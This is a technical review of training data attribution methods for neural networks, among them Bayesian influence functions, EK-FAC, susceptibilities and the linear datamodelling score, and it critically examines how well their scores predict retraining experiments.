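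The leading term of the local BIF shows how this could happen. Take two directions in weight space, one that improves the recognition of fruit in general and one that favours lemons over oranges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lemon's loss has slopes 3 and 1 along them, the orange's loss has slopes 3 and $-1$, and the training loss has curvatures 100 and 1. With no damping, the orange's helpfulness to the lemon is $9/100-1/1=-0.91$, so the orange hurts. The Inception run used $\gamma=1{,}000$ and $n\beta=10$, which puts the curvature threshold at 100. Adding this to each curvature gives $9/200-1/101=+0.035$, so the orange helps. Damping suppresses the distinction between lemons and oranges because that distinction lies in a flat direction. Koh and Liang saw a similar reversal with handwritten digits, where including the inverse Hessian changed many images from helpful to harmful.

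A second effect may inflate the agreement between the two methods. Adam and colleagues found that images with the same label often correlate for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. They ran the sampler for 10 steps on an untrained network and could recover every image's label from the correlations. The last layer accounts for this. It has a separate set of weights for each class, and random noise in the weights for "lemon" raises or lowers the lemon score of many images together. For small noise of equal size in all the last-layer weights, the covariance of two losses is proportional to

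$$(x\cdot x')\,\big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs that the two images send to the last layer, $p$ and $p'$ are the predicted probabilities, and $y$ and $y'$ have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001. The bracket is then 0.999 for two images with the same label and $-0.001$ for two with different labels. Same-label images therefore stand out before the network has learned anything, and the remaining pairs have correlations very close to zero.

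Adam and colleagues report that gradient-based methods have similar problems and often leave out the last layer for that reason. When the BIF and EK-FAC both match a fox terrier with other fox terriers, part of the agreement may come from the shared label. Matches across classes, such as a telephone with a camera, are better evidence of learned similarity because those images don't share a label.

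### The loss kernel

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is the matrix of posterior covariances between the losses of any set of inputs, including inputs the network never trained on. It is the BIF without the minus sign and without the distinction between training examples and queries. On the training data it is the same kind of matrix as Iba's $W$. Adam and colleagues add a way to map the inputs. They normalise the kernel to correlations, define the distance between two inputs as one minus their correlation, and plot the inputs in a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours close together.

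The first test of Bayesian influence functions used a case where part of the answer was known in advance. A two-layer transformer learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. If the two tasks used separate weights, the total loss would split into one part per task. The penalty on distance from the trained weights splits the same way, so the local posterior would be a product of two independent distributions. Every covariance between an addition problem and a division problem would then be zero.

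Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, using 30 chains of 800 draws. Covariances between problems from different tasks clustered narrowly around zero, and those within a task were much larger. The map showed one cluster for addition, one for division and a small one for divisions with a dividend of zero. A single axis, calculated from how much the sampling changed each problem's loss, separated the tasks with a score of 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was fairly easy, since separate vocabularies already give each task its own input weights. Adam and colleagues say they do not know whether the network uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

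They then mapped 10,000 ImageNet validation images using Inception-v1, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. To remove the label effect, they barred images with the same label from being neighbours. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and split the animals into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. As a numerical check, they counted how often each image's 30 nearest neighbours shared a category with it in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its labels. Neighbours shared categories more often than chance, especially for images with very specific labels.

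Which images were neighbours in the map depended on the localisation strength, $\gamma$. With $n\beta$ fixed at 20, neighbours tended to have similar colours when $\gamma$ was 100. At 1,300, colour mattered less and WordNet categories much more. This sweep varied one of the settings that Kreer and colleagues blame for the lemon result, but it did not compare the signs of the scores with EK-FAC's, so it does not test their explanation. It also creates a risk of circularity, because a researcher who chose $\gamma$ for making the map resemble WordNet could not then count the resemblance as evidence for the method.

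### Susceptibilities

The observable in a BIF does not have to be the loss of a query. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, tie it to one component of the network, such as an attention head, which is a unit that moves information between positions in a text. Their observable $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss $L$ when the weights of component $C$ vary and all others keep their trained values. They then ask how its posterior average responds when the training data contain slightly more of some kind of text. For a single token $y$ after a context $x$, the response is

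$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big),$$

which they call a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. The average loss appears in it because mixing in more of one token leaves less room for the rest of the data. Using a query's loss as the observable and adding an example instead of mixing it in gives the BIF.

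Baker and colleagues subtract each component's mean and then interpret the sign. When the value is negative, changes to the component that damage the model overall also tend to make the token less likely, so the component probably helps to predict it. They call this "expression". A positive value suggests that the component works against the token, which they call "suppression". They looked for a simple relation to the prediction and suppression neurons that other researchers had identified but did not find one, so these labels are interpretations rather than established mechanisms.

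Their experiment used a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and eight attention heads per layer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and built a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The first pattern was shared by all heads and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second.

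The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated exactly the five heads that earlier work, using other methods, had identified as the induction circuit from the rest. This circuit predicts that a pair of tokens seen earlier in a text will occur again. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so a random split would rarely match the known circuit in even one layer. The induction circuit also fell on one side of the second pattern in all four independently trained models. The third pattern was more loosely connected to heads that match closing brackets. The approach requires a separate sampling run for every component, which Baker and colleagues consider the main obstacle to using it at larger scale.

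Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M. They computed a vector for each of 780,000 tokens in context, with one susceptibility per attention head. They then linked each token to those with the most similar vectors and found 510 clusters with few links to the rest of the network. The clusters do not simply sort tokens by spelling, since an asterisk used for multiplication fell into different clusters from one that marks emphasis in formatted text. The letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared another.

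A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also read 30 clusters chosen at random and judged that in most of them a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens. They then compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rate. A token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features.

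The clusters also remained fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the vectors with larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random groups of tokens did not. The researchers found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they searched for new ones in the larger models. This could be because sampling is poorer in bigger networks or because each pattern is diluted among many others.

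### What similar content proves

Most of these results are persuasive because the matched items seem similar to a person. A reader would expect any method that measures similarity to match "three" with "3", even one that ignores the training data. The 10,000 images in the ImageNet map formed sensible groups even though they were validation images, which the network had not trained on and which cannot have affected it. They formed these groups because the network treats similar images similarly. Adam and colleagues state that their kernel shows functional correlation, not causation, and recommend it for generating hypotheses.

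The scores are somewhat more meaningful for real training examples. The BIF is by definition the response of the local posterior to more weight on an example, so an accurate estimate does describe an effect of the data, though only on that distribution. However, the posterior correlation leaves out the size of the effect, which can be negligible. For example, identical images have a correlation of exactly 1, so if the training set contained a thousand copies of an image, all of them would top the list for that image, even though removing one would change almost nothing. A list of near-duplicates may therefore correctly identify the kind of data behind a behaviour but be a poor guide to what any single image contributed.

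A list that makes no sense is also only weak evidence against a method. An example may affect a query through a shared mechanism that no reader would guess, and a person looking for resemblance would discard it. The oranges are a milder case of this problem. Either a positive or a negative score would be plausible for them, so looking at the images cannot settle which method correctly predicts the effect of retraining.

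Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used retraining to test a prediction they had drawn from susceptibilities. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 by 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every grid contained a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top, but the share of occupied sites varied. They measured how the model's loss responded at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to reach the top. The response was stronger for sparser grids throughout training, so they predicted that sparse grids make the rule about paths easier to learn. They then retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids. Models trained on the sparse mix learned sooner to generate paths that reach the top, and those trained on the dense mix took longer.

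## How well the scores predict retraining

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues retrained a model to check one prediction about two mixes of data. A general test of attribution has to check the scores of thousands of training examples with far fewer training runs. The usual solution is to retrain the model on random subsets of the data and compare the resulting losses with those the scores predict. Park and colleagues proposed this test in the paper that introduced TRAK, and called the result the linear datamodelling score (LDS).

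The researchers thought that judging the top-ranked examples by eye was too subjective, and that side tasks such as finding mislabelled images depended too much on the details of the task.

### The definition

Let $\tau_{ji}$ be the score of training example $i$ for query $j$, for instance the BIF of the example on the query's loss. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each containing the same share $\alpha$ of the training set, and train a new model on each. Write $\phi_j(S_k)$ for the loss of the $k$-th new model on query $j$. The scores predict this loss by simple addition:

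$$g_j(S_k)=\sum_{i\in S_k}\tau_{ji}.$$

The LDS for query $j$ is the rank correlation between the actual and the predicted losses over the $m$ models,

$$\mathrm{LDS}_j=\rho\big(\phi_j(S_1),\dots,\phi_j(S_m);\;g_j(S_1),\dots,g_j(S_m)\big),$$

and the LDS of a method is the average over all queries. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number by its rank. It is 1 when the two orders agree completely, $-1$ when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable average.

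A full linear prediction would start from the loss of the model trained on all the data and subtract the scores of the examples left out. This differs from $g_j$ only by a constant for each query, which the definition omits because it doesn't affect the ranks.

Suppose there are four training examples, A to D, and two queries. The scores of A, B, C and D are $-0.4$, $-0.2$, $-0.1$ and 0 for query 1, and 0, $-0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.9$ for query 2. A negative score means the example lowers the query's loss. The table gives invented losses for four retrained models.

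| Retrained on | Query 1, predicted | Query 1, actual | Query 2, predicted | Query 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| A, C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| B, D | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

For query 1, the scores swap the first two models but otherwise rank them correctly, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. For query 2, the whole ranking is correct, so the correlation is 1. The LDS is the average of the two, 0.9.

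### Ranking across queries or across models

Kreer and colleagues cite this definition but print a different formula. For each retrained model, they correlate the actual and predicted losses over the queries, and then average over the models. In every row of the example, Query 1 has the lower actual loss. The scores predict this only for the model trained on A and B, so the rank correlations are 1, $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$, and the average is $-0.5$, compared with 0.9 under the cited definition.

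The difference comes from each query's baseline loss, a constant that the original definition could safely omit. Query 2 has a high loss whatever the model trained on, and a sum of scores doesn't include this baseline. Adding each query's baseline loss to the predictions would fix the printed formula but make the test nearly worthless. A hard test image tends to stay hard from one retrained network to the next, so a method that ignored the subsets and returned the baseline losses would do very well on the test.

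Judging by the published numbers, the experiments seem to have followed Park and colleagues' version after all. In the language-model test described below, Kreer and colleagues retrained 100 models, used 256 queries and reported standard deviations of the LDS between 0.109 and 0.125. By chance, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.10 over 100 unrelated pairs and about 0.06 over 256. The reported spread is close to 0.10, which is what ranking across the models would produce. This evidence is not conclusive, because the queries' losses are not independent of one another.

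### What a high score requires

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the LDS unchanged, so the factor $\beta$ by which the local BIF differs from the true response of the posterior does not affect it. A method can therefore have a good LDS while misjudging the size of every effect.

The LDS is also a weak test of the highest-ranked examples, which are the ones users look at. If each example enters a subset independently, the variance of the predicted loss is $\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i\tau_{ji}^2$. If one of 4,096 training examples has a score ten times as large as each of the others, it contributes $100/(100+4{,}095)$, or about 2.4%, of this variance. A method that set that score to zero would lose about 1% of its LDS.

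A method can get a good part of its score from broad effects such as class balance. In a pool of 4,750 images with ten equal classes, a random half contains about 238 images of each class, give or take 11. Training on a subset with more cats probably lowers the loss on cat photographs, and a method that gave every cat image the same value would predict this. Adam and colleagues found that the last layer makes the losses of same-label images move together even in an untrained network, so part of any loss-based method's score may come from the label alone.

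Kreer and colleagues say they include each example with probability $\alpha$, so subset sizes vary. With 4,096 examples and $\alpha = 0.5$, a subset has 2,048 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Since more data usually lowers the loss, a method can score slightly better just by predicting a lower loss for larger subsets.

Randomness in training limits how high the LDS can be. Suppose the choice of subset causes a variance of $s^2$ in a query's loss, and random starting weights and data order add a variance of $v$. Even perfect scores then correlate with the measured losses at only $\sqrt{s^2/(s^2+v)}$, which is 0.5 when $v$ is three times $s^2$. An LDS of 0.2 may be a poor result or a fairly good one, depending on how noisy the retraining was. Averaging several runs per subset would raise this limit, but Kreer and colleagues trained one model per subset.

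Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to score well if training with noisy gradients approximates Bayesian inference, so testing the BIF against retraining also tests that hypothesis.

### Image classification on CIFAR-10

The main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with 1,972,792 weights. Kreer and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a short warm-up before each run. From the remaining 47,500, they took a pool of images to score, varying its size. They retrained the network from scratch on 100 random subsets of the pool, each containing 10% to 70% of its images. The queries were the 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole procedure, including the retraining and scoring, five times with different random seeds, and compared the BIF with EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity.

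The BIF and EK-FAC predicted retraining about equally well. EK-FAC was slightly better with large pools, though by less than the margin of error, and the BIF was slightly better with small ones. Both did better than gradient similarity and TRAK throughout.

Kreer and colleagues ran TRAK on only the one checkpoint that the other methods used, instead of its usual several models. They say that averaging might improve its scores, and that they included TRAK mainly for reference because they were interested in methods that scale to more than a billion weights. In Park and colleagues' own benchmark, which also used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, TRAK averaged over several models clearly beat the influence-function estimators of the time. The two results do not conflict, since Kreer and colleagues used a stronger version of the influence function and a weaker version of TRAK.

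All the methods predicted retraining better as the pool of training images shrank. Kreer and colleagues explain that losing a few images is then a larger relative change. The number of cats in a random half varies by about 1.5% with the full 47,500 images and by about 4.6% with a tenth of them. The training data therefore differ more from one retrained network to the next, while the noise from random starting weights need not grow in proportion.

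It is less clear why the BIF gained on EK-FAC in small pools. The BIF may respond to features of the loss landscape beyond its curvature. Kreer and colleagues mention this explanation but don't endorse it, and they cannot rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or some more mundane difference. They fitted EK-FAC and ran the sampler on the full training data with fixed settings, so an image's score, including the relative size of the BIF's higher-order terms, did not depend on the size of the pool. If those terms helped, they did so by predicting the effect of larger changes to the data, and no experiment has isolated that.

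The retraining was also very short. Kreer and colleagues trained the checkpoint used to compute the scores for eight epochs, or passes over the data, and each retrained network for one. The batch size was 1,024, so a subset of half the 4,750-image pool fills only two to three batches, and a subset of a tenth fills less than one. Half of the full data fills about 23. Apart from the warm-up, the retrained networks therefore took few steps on the data whose influence the test measures.

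After one small step, the effect of an example on a query is proportional to the dot product of their gradients at the weights where the step began. Such a test measures what an example contributes early in learning, but the scores came from a fully trained network. Gradient similarity, the crudest method, still did worse than the BIF and EK-FAC when computed at the finished weights, so the short training did not simply favour it. But the result is only weak evidence of how well the BIF would predict full-length retraining.

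### Variation between seeds

The LDS varied substantially across the five repeats, but the scores for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure of attribution methods or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual examples.

Both are possible. The scores also move together for a simpler reason. Within one repeat, all the methods use the same checkpoint and are tested against the same 100 retrained networks, so an unusual checkpoint or an unusually noisy batch of networks lowers all the scores.

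The error bars on each method's average include variation that all methods share, so they overstate the uncertainty about which method is better. Taking the difference between two methods within each repeat would compare them more precisely. Even then, five repeats do not allow much confidence about a narrow lead, because one of two equally good methods would win all five by chance one time in 16.

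### Settings on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000 and $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000, using a pool of a tenth of the data. With burn-in, the LDS was stable across the runs whose loss trace converged, at each retraining subset size.

The claim of stability would reassure a user who cannot do any retraining, because watching the loss trace would be enough. But that claim applies to runs with burn-in, and the published comparison used none.

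If the LDS really is the same at both ends of the sweep, curvature weighting cannot be the main reason the BIF scores higher than gradient similarity. The curvature threshold $\gamma/n\beta$, below which a direction counts as flat, runs from 0.33 to 1,000. At the upper end, the leading term of the BIF should be close to gradient similarity, which scored lower in the main comparison. The BIF's advantage could come from its higher-order terms or from the sampler. A preconditioned sampler gives each weight its own step size, and the draws from a short chain still depend on those step sizes. Scoring the images by gradient similarity with the same step sizes would separate these explanations.

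### A fine-tuned language model

Kreer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They started from a checkpoint partway through its original training and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, split into 4,096 training sequences and 256 query sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They then fine-tuned 100 models, each on a random half of the training sequences, and compared these models' losses on the query sequences with the predictions.

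| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC and a little over half as high as gradient similarity, which needs no sampling or curvature estimates. Kreer and colleagues report no score for TRAK because they knew of no public implementation for large language models.

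The BIF's result was also the best from a wide search over settings. The LDS was sensitive to the settings here, though it had barely depended on them on CIFAR-10. A user without retrained models could not have run this search, because judging each setting requires the retraining experiments that attribution is meant to replace. Picking the best of many runs also inflates the result slightly, because part of the best run's lead is due to chance with these particular 100 models.

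Each fine-tuning run made one pass over 2,048 sequences, half of the 4,096, with a batch size of 256, so it took eight optimiser steps. This helps to explain why gradient similarity did so well. Over eight small steps, a model's weights change by little more than a sum of rescaled gradients, and the curvature of the loss has little effect.

The BIF may also have had difficulty partly because its covariances described a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which the fine-tuned models lay. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.00003, fine-tuning shifted a typical weight by 0.00024 at most. The sampler used a $\gamma$ of 50,000, which lets a weight vary by about 0.0045 in flat directions, nearly 20 times as far.

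The sampler also varied only the attention weights, although fine-tuning changed all the model's weights, so the BIF missed any influence that passed through the multilayer perceptrons.

Sampling noise is another possible explanation. Adding up the scores of 2,000 sequences does not average the noise away, because the sum of the covariances between a query's loss and each sequence's loss equals the covariance between the query's loss and the subset's total loss. The accuracy of that one covariance depends on the number of draws, however many sequences the subset contains. The run had 1,200 draws, but in flat directions neighbouring draws are so similar that the 1,200 are equivalent to about 60 independent ones.

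If noise were the only reason the BIF's LDS is 0.11 rather than EK-FAC's 0.22, the noise in its predictions would need three times the variance of the real differences between subsets. Doubling the number of draws would then raise the LDS to about 0.14. If it stayed at 0.11, something other than noise would be the cause.

Kreer and colleagues compared two ways of computing the scores. One averaged the token losses in each sequence and correlated these averages across sequences. The other computed the covariance for every pair of tokens and averaged the results. Both gave the same LDS, and they kept the first because it is faster by orders of magnitude. If both versions used covariances, they must agree, because the covariance of two averages is the average of the covariances. The comparison then only confirms that the code is correct. However, they call the first version a correlation matrix.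 If they did normalise it, the agreement would be informative, because correlations do not add up over a subset as the LDS assumes.

### The state-of-the-art claim

In the abstract of their conference paper, Kreer and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments". An earlier workshop version, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, claimed only performance comparable to methods like EK-FAC. The earlier claim fits the evidence better. On CIFAR-10 the BIF matched the best baseline and led in small pools, though that lead may or may not hold up. On the language model it came last of three. The main text says the BIF did worse than EK-FAC there, but the figures are in an appendix.

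Kreer and colleagues argue that the gap comes from immature sampling practice, not from a fundamental limit of the BIF. They say nobody yet understands how the inverse temperature $\beta$, the localisation strength and the step size interact in language models, and they expect better samplers and a principled choice of settings to close the gap.

The reply is plausible, because more draws, other weights or tighter localisation could improve the BIF, while EK-FAC's structural errors have no such remedy. It would be more convincing with an experiment showing that the LDS rises as the sampling improves. Ji and colleagues had difficulty with Pythia-1B, where the draws either changed the model's predictions or did not reflect the training loss, which suggests that the problem may get worse as models grow. The argument for the BIF is largely its speed on big language models, but retraining tests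 at that size require too much computation. The one language model on which Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF's accuracy had 14 million weights, and the largest model in their timing comparison had 200 times as many.

Only the BIF's developers appear to have published LDS results for it. A replication by another group, with longer retraining and several runs per subset, would be more informative than another sweep of settings.

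### Other tests on language models

Classical influence functions have problems of their own on language models, so matching EK-FAC would not by itself show that a method finds the right data. Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs of models to create a test with a known answer. In each pair, one model was trained with the sentences that show some property and the other without them. If only the first model learned the property, those sentences must have taught it, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top for queries that depend on the property.

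The first set of properties was grammatical. English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and a model can learn this restriction from sentences that pair "there are" with a quantifier. The other grammatical features were reflexive pronouns such as "himself", words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, and word order in questions with "which". The second set consisted of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

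Sindlinger and colleagues counted a property as learned if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than every incorrect variant and the other model did not. They then ranked up to five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence, and separately by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on an incorrect one. The second ranking cancels the effect of whatever the two sentences share, such as their topic and most of their words, and should leave only the influence on the property.

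The comparison covered gradient similarity, K-FAC, TrackStar (the method built for whole pretraining corpora) and BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but not all of them had the target property. The share that did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. In the earlier K-FAC figures, a little over half of the top ten had the grammatical feature.

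The experiment on facts was harder to set up. Only 601 of the benchmark's 7,731 relations had their two names appear together more than ten times in the 5.6 billion training tokens. A model trained on that text answered 3.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 7.1% and 10.1% for the original GPT-2 models. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained another model on Wikipedia.

They also collect earlier, discouraging results on facts. TrackStar did worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a given fact. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining* found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. These tests measure something different from the LDS. A person would look for passages that state the fact, but a model may have learned it mostly from other text, and only retraining can show whether it did. Sindlinger and colleagues' design comes closer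 because it retrains the model, but it removes the whole group of sentences at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also fails for abilities that a model learns by combining many unrelated examples, because no filter could isolate those examples.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on five tasks to see how closely they agree with one another. Four methods used gradients, including a classical influence function. Three used the model's internal states, two used the similarity of text embeddings from a separate model, and three used word overlap. They tested seven language models from three families, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

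They measured agreement between the methods in three ways. First, they checked whether the same documents lie close together in each method's representation. Second, they compared the methods' full rankings of the training data. Third, for each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a simple classifier to predict from one method's scores which document in a pair another method would rank higher.

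Methods of the same kind had very similar representations, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Methods of different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended far more on the task than on the model. Earlier studies had found that similarity-based methods, which need little compute, perform about as well as gradient-based methods on tasks such as tracing facts. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that those tasks require only a rough sense of which of two documents matters more, and that methods can agree on this without agreeing about the whole training set. In the individual cases they read, quirks of the prompts and shared words accounted for part of the agreement between different kinds of methods.

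This study included no retraining, so it cannot show which methods are right, but low agreement between methods limits how many of them can be very good. If two predictors each correlate at 0.9 with the truth, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, but if each correlates at only 0.2, they can be uncorrelated. Two methods with scores like those of EK-FAC and gradient similarity on Pythia-14M could therefore produce completely different lists of influential documents and still have about the same LDS.

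## Attribution over a distribution of trained models

Two training runs on the same data end in different models, so removing a training example shifts the distribution of models that training can produce. Every attribution score describes a distribution of models, and methods differ in which distribution they use. The distribution produced by full retraining is closest to what a developer wants to know about, but sampling it takes the most computation. The BIF's local posterior covers only weights near one trained model.

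### Retraining runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution over final weights. They define an example's influence as the change in the distribution of a measurement, such as a query's loss, when that example is removed from the training set. This change can be measured by comparing means or variances, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

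The choice of measure matters because a distribution can change while its mean stays the same. Suppose every training run outputs 0.5 for a query, but after one example is removed, half the runs output 0 and half output 1. The mean is still 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a regression task with one input. Removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models far more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they identified examples whose removal was predicted to lower the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

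The linear datamodelling score, which ranks retrained models by loss, tests only the mean, so they propose versions of it for the other differences. The BIF extends to the variance at no extra cost. Differentiating the posterior variance of an observable $\phi$ with respect to an example's count gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{Var}(\phi)}{\partial a_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big((\phi-\mathbb{E}[\phi])^2,\;\ell_i\big),$$

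which one can compute from the loss traces already stored.

Leave-one-out retraining has a poor reputation as a test of influence functions, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute to noise between training runs. If removing an example changes a query's average loss by 0.01 while the loss varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A method can therefore predict the distribution of losses well and still correlate poorly with results from a few runs.

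To avoid retraining, they start from models trained on all the data and shift each one to where it would have ended without the example. The most direct way to find the shift is unrolled differentiation, which tracks how the parameters at every training step would respond to giving the example slightly less weight. Their version needs no stored checkpoints, but it follows only one example or group at a time, and every step requires multiplying the current response by the batch's Hessian. Scoring a whole dataset this way would take many times the compute of training.

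Their main theorem says that for long training with suitably shrinking steps, the response settles to the classical formula plus a part that lies in the flat directions of the loss. For an average loss over $N$ examples with Hessian $\bar H$, the shift caused by removing example $k$ is then

$$\frac1N\,\bar H^{+}\,\nabla\ell_k(w).$$

Here $\bar H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian along curved directions and ignores flat ones. In the model with output $w_1w_2$ and targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, different runs end at different points on the curve $w_1w_2=3$. At $(1,3)$, each unit of extra weight on the target 6 moves $(w_1,w_2)$ by $(0.225,\,0.075)$, which raises the product by the correct 0.75. The product rises by the same amount at every other point on the curve, so trained models scattered along the old curve move onto the new one. This explains how classical influence functions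 can work without a unique minimum.

The theorem does not cover all singular models, because it requires every nonzero curvature at the minima to stay above a fixed positive bound. The model with output $w_1w_2$ and targets $+1$ and $-1$ violates this condition. At the minimum $(a,0)$, the formula shifts $w_2$ by $1/(2a)$ per unit of extra weight on the $+1$ target. The output correctly changes by 0.5, but the shift in $w_2$ grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero.

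A second theorem assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a setting of the weights falls exponentially with its loss. At low temperature, the classical formula gives the best small displacement of the weights for turning the distribution trained with the example into the one trained without it. This requires the example's loss to be the same at all the lowest minima. Otherwise, counting the example more heavily in training would favour some minima over others, and a small displacement cannot describe a model that ends up at a different minimum.

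The tests were small. On a regression dataset of concrete strength, the classical formula's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of unrolled differentiation late in training. The part in the flat directions hardly affected the measurements. Because both estimates were for the same training runs, their agreement does not show that either would predict the behaviour of a large network retrained from new starting weights.

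### Effects hidden by training noise

Before attributing a prediction to a training example, one can check whether the example has a detectable effect. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) did this by training ten networks with each example and ten without it. They kept the last five checkpoints of each run and tested whether the average change in a query's loss exceeded the spread between models. With 500 training images, this takes about 5,000 training runs, so they used only small datasets (150 handwritten digits from three classes, or 500 CIFAR-10 images).

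The table gives the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images for a two-layer convolutional network. A low value means the effect can be distinguished from noise.

| Data and source of randomness | Actual removal | Influence function | Normalised gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits, new batch order only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
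| CIFAR-10, new starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, new batch order only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Starting weights caused more noise than batch order, and larger models were noisier. On the digits, with only the batch order varying, the average p-value for actual removal rose from 0.025 to 0.786 when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the small network with a vision transformer. They recommend trusting attribution only for the rare pairs whose effect is consistent across runs. Estimates from normalised gradient similarity appear far more certain than those from real retraining, which they interpret as overconfidence.

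These p-values are only a rough guide. If no example had any effect, a calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 mean that the test overstates the noise. This is probably because each run without an example shares its starting weights and batch order with a run that includes it. These matched runs are very similar, but the test measures spread over all pairings of runs, including unmatched ones. The ordering of the settings is more believable than any single p-value.

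On the digits, with new starting weights, none of the estimation methods gave average scores that correlated with the effect of actually removing an example from training. Influence functions and gradient similarity did correlate with the effect of one more training step on the example. These two methods measure a small change to the finished model, whereas removing an example changes the whole course of training.

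### What the classical formula approximates

Bae and colleagues had already described that small change with their proximal Bregman response function, which penalises drift in the model's outputs and weights. They measure the drift of an output from $y^s$ to $y$ with the Bregman divergence of the loss $\mathcal L$,

$$D(y,y^s)=\mathcal L(y)-\mathcal L(y^s)-\nabla\mathcal L(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. The true label cancels out in both cases, so the objective trains the model to match its earlier outputs rather than to fit the data better.

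The same objective explains why the classical formula predicted a fall of 0.875 from removing the 6 when training of the one-weight model stopped at $w=2.5$. If the model is otherwise trained to keep its output at 2.5 on all four examples, 0.875 is the exact rate at which the output changes with the weight given to the 6.

Bae and colleagues' result holds at any checkpoint, whereas the theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues applies only to a run that has converged. Together they suggest that the classical formula best predicts the effect of retraining late in training, in smooth valleys of the loss, and when the retrained model would follow nearly the same path as the original.

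### Specifying the counterfactual

Two scores can disagree without either being wrong if they predict different quantities. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the quantity by three choices. These are the behaviour to measure, such as a query's loss or the score of one answer; the change to the training example, such as removing it or slightly upweighting it; and the training process that turns the change into a new model. They call a difference in any of these a specification mismatch, and use "approximation error" only for methods that estimate the same quantity with different accuracy.

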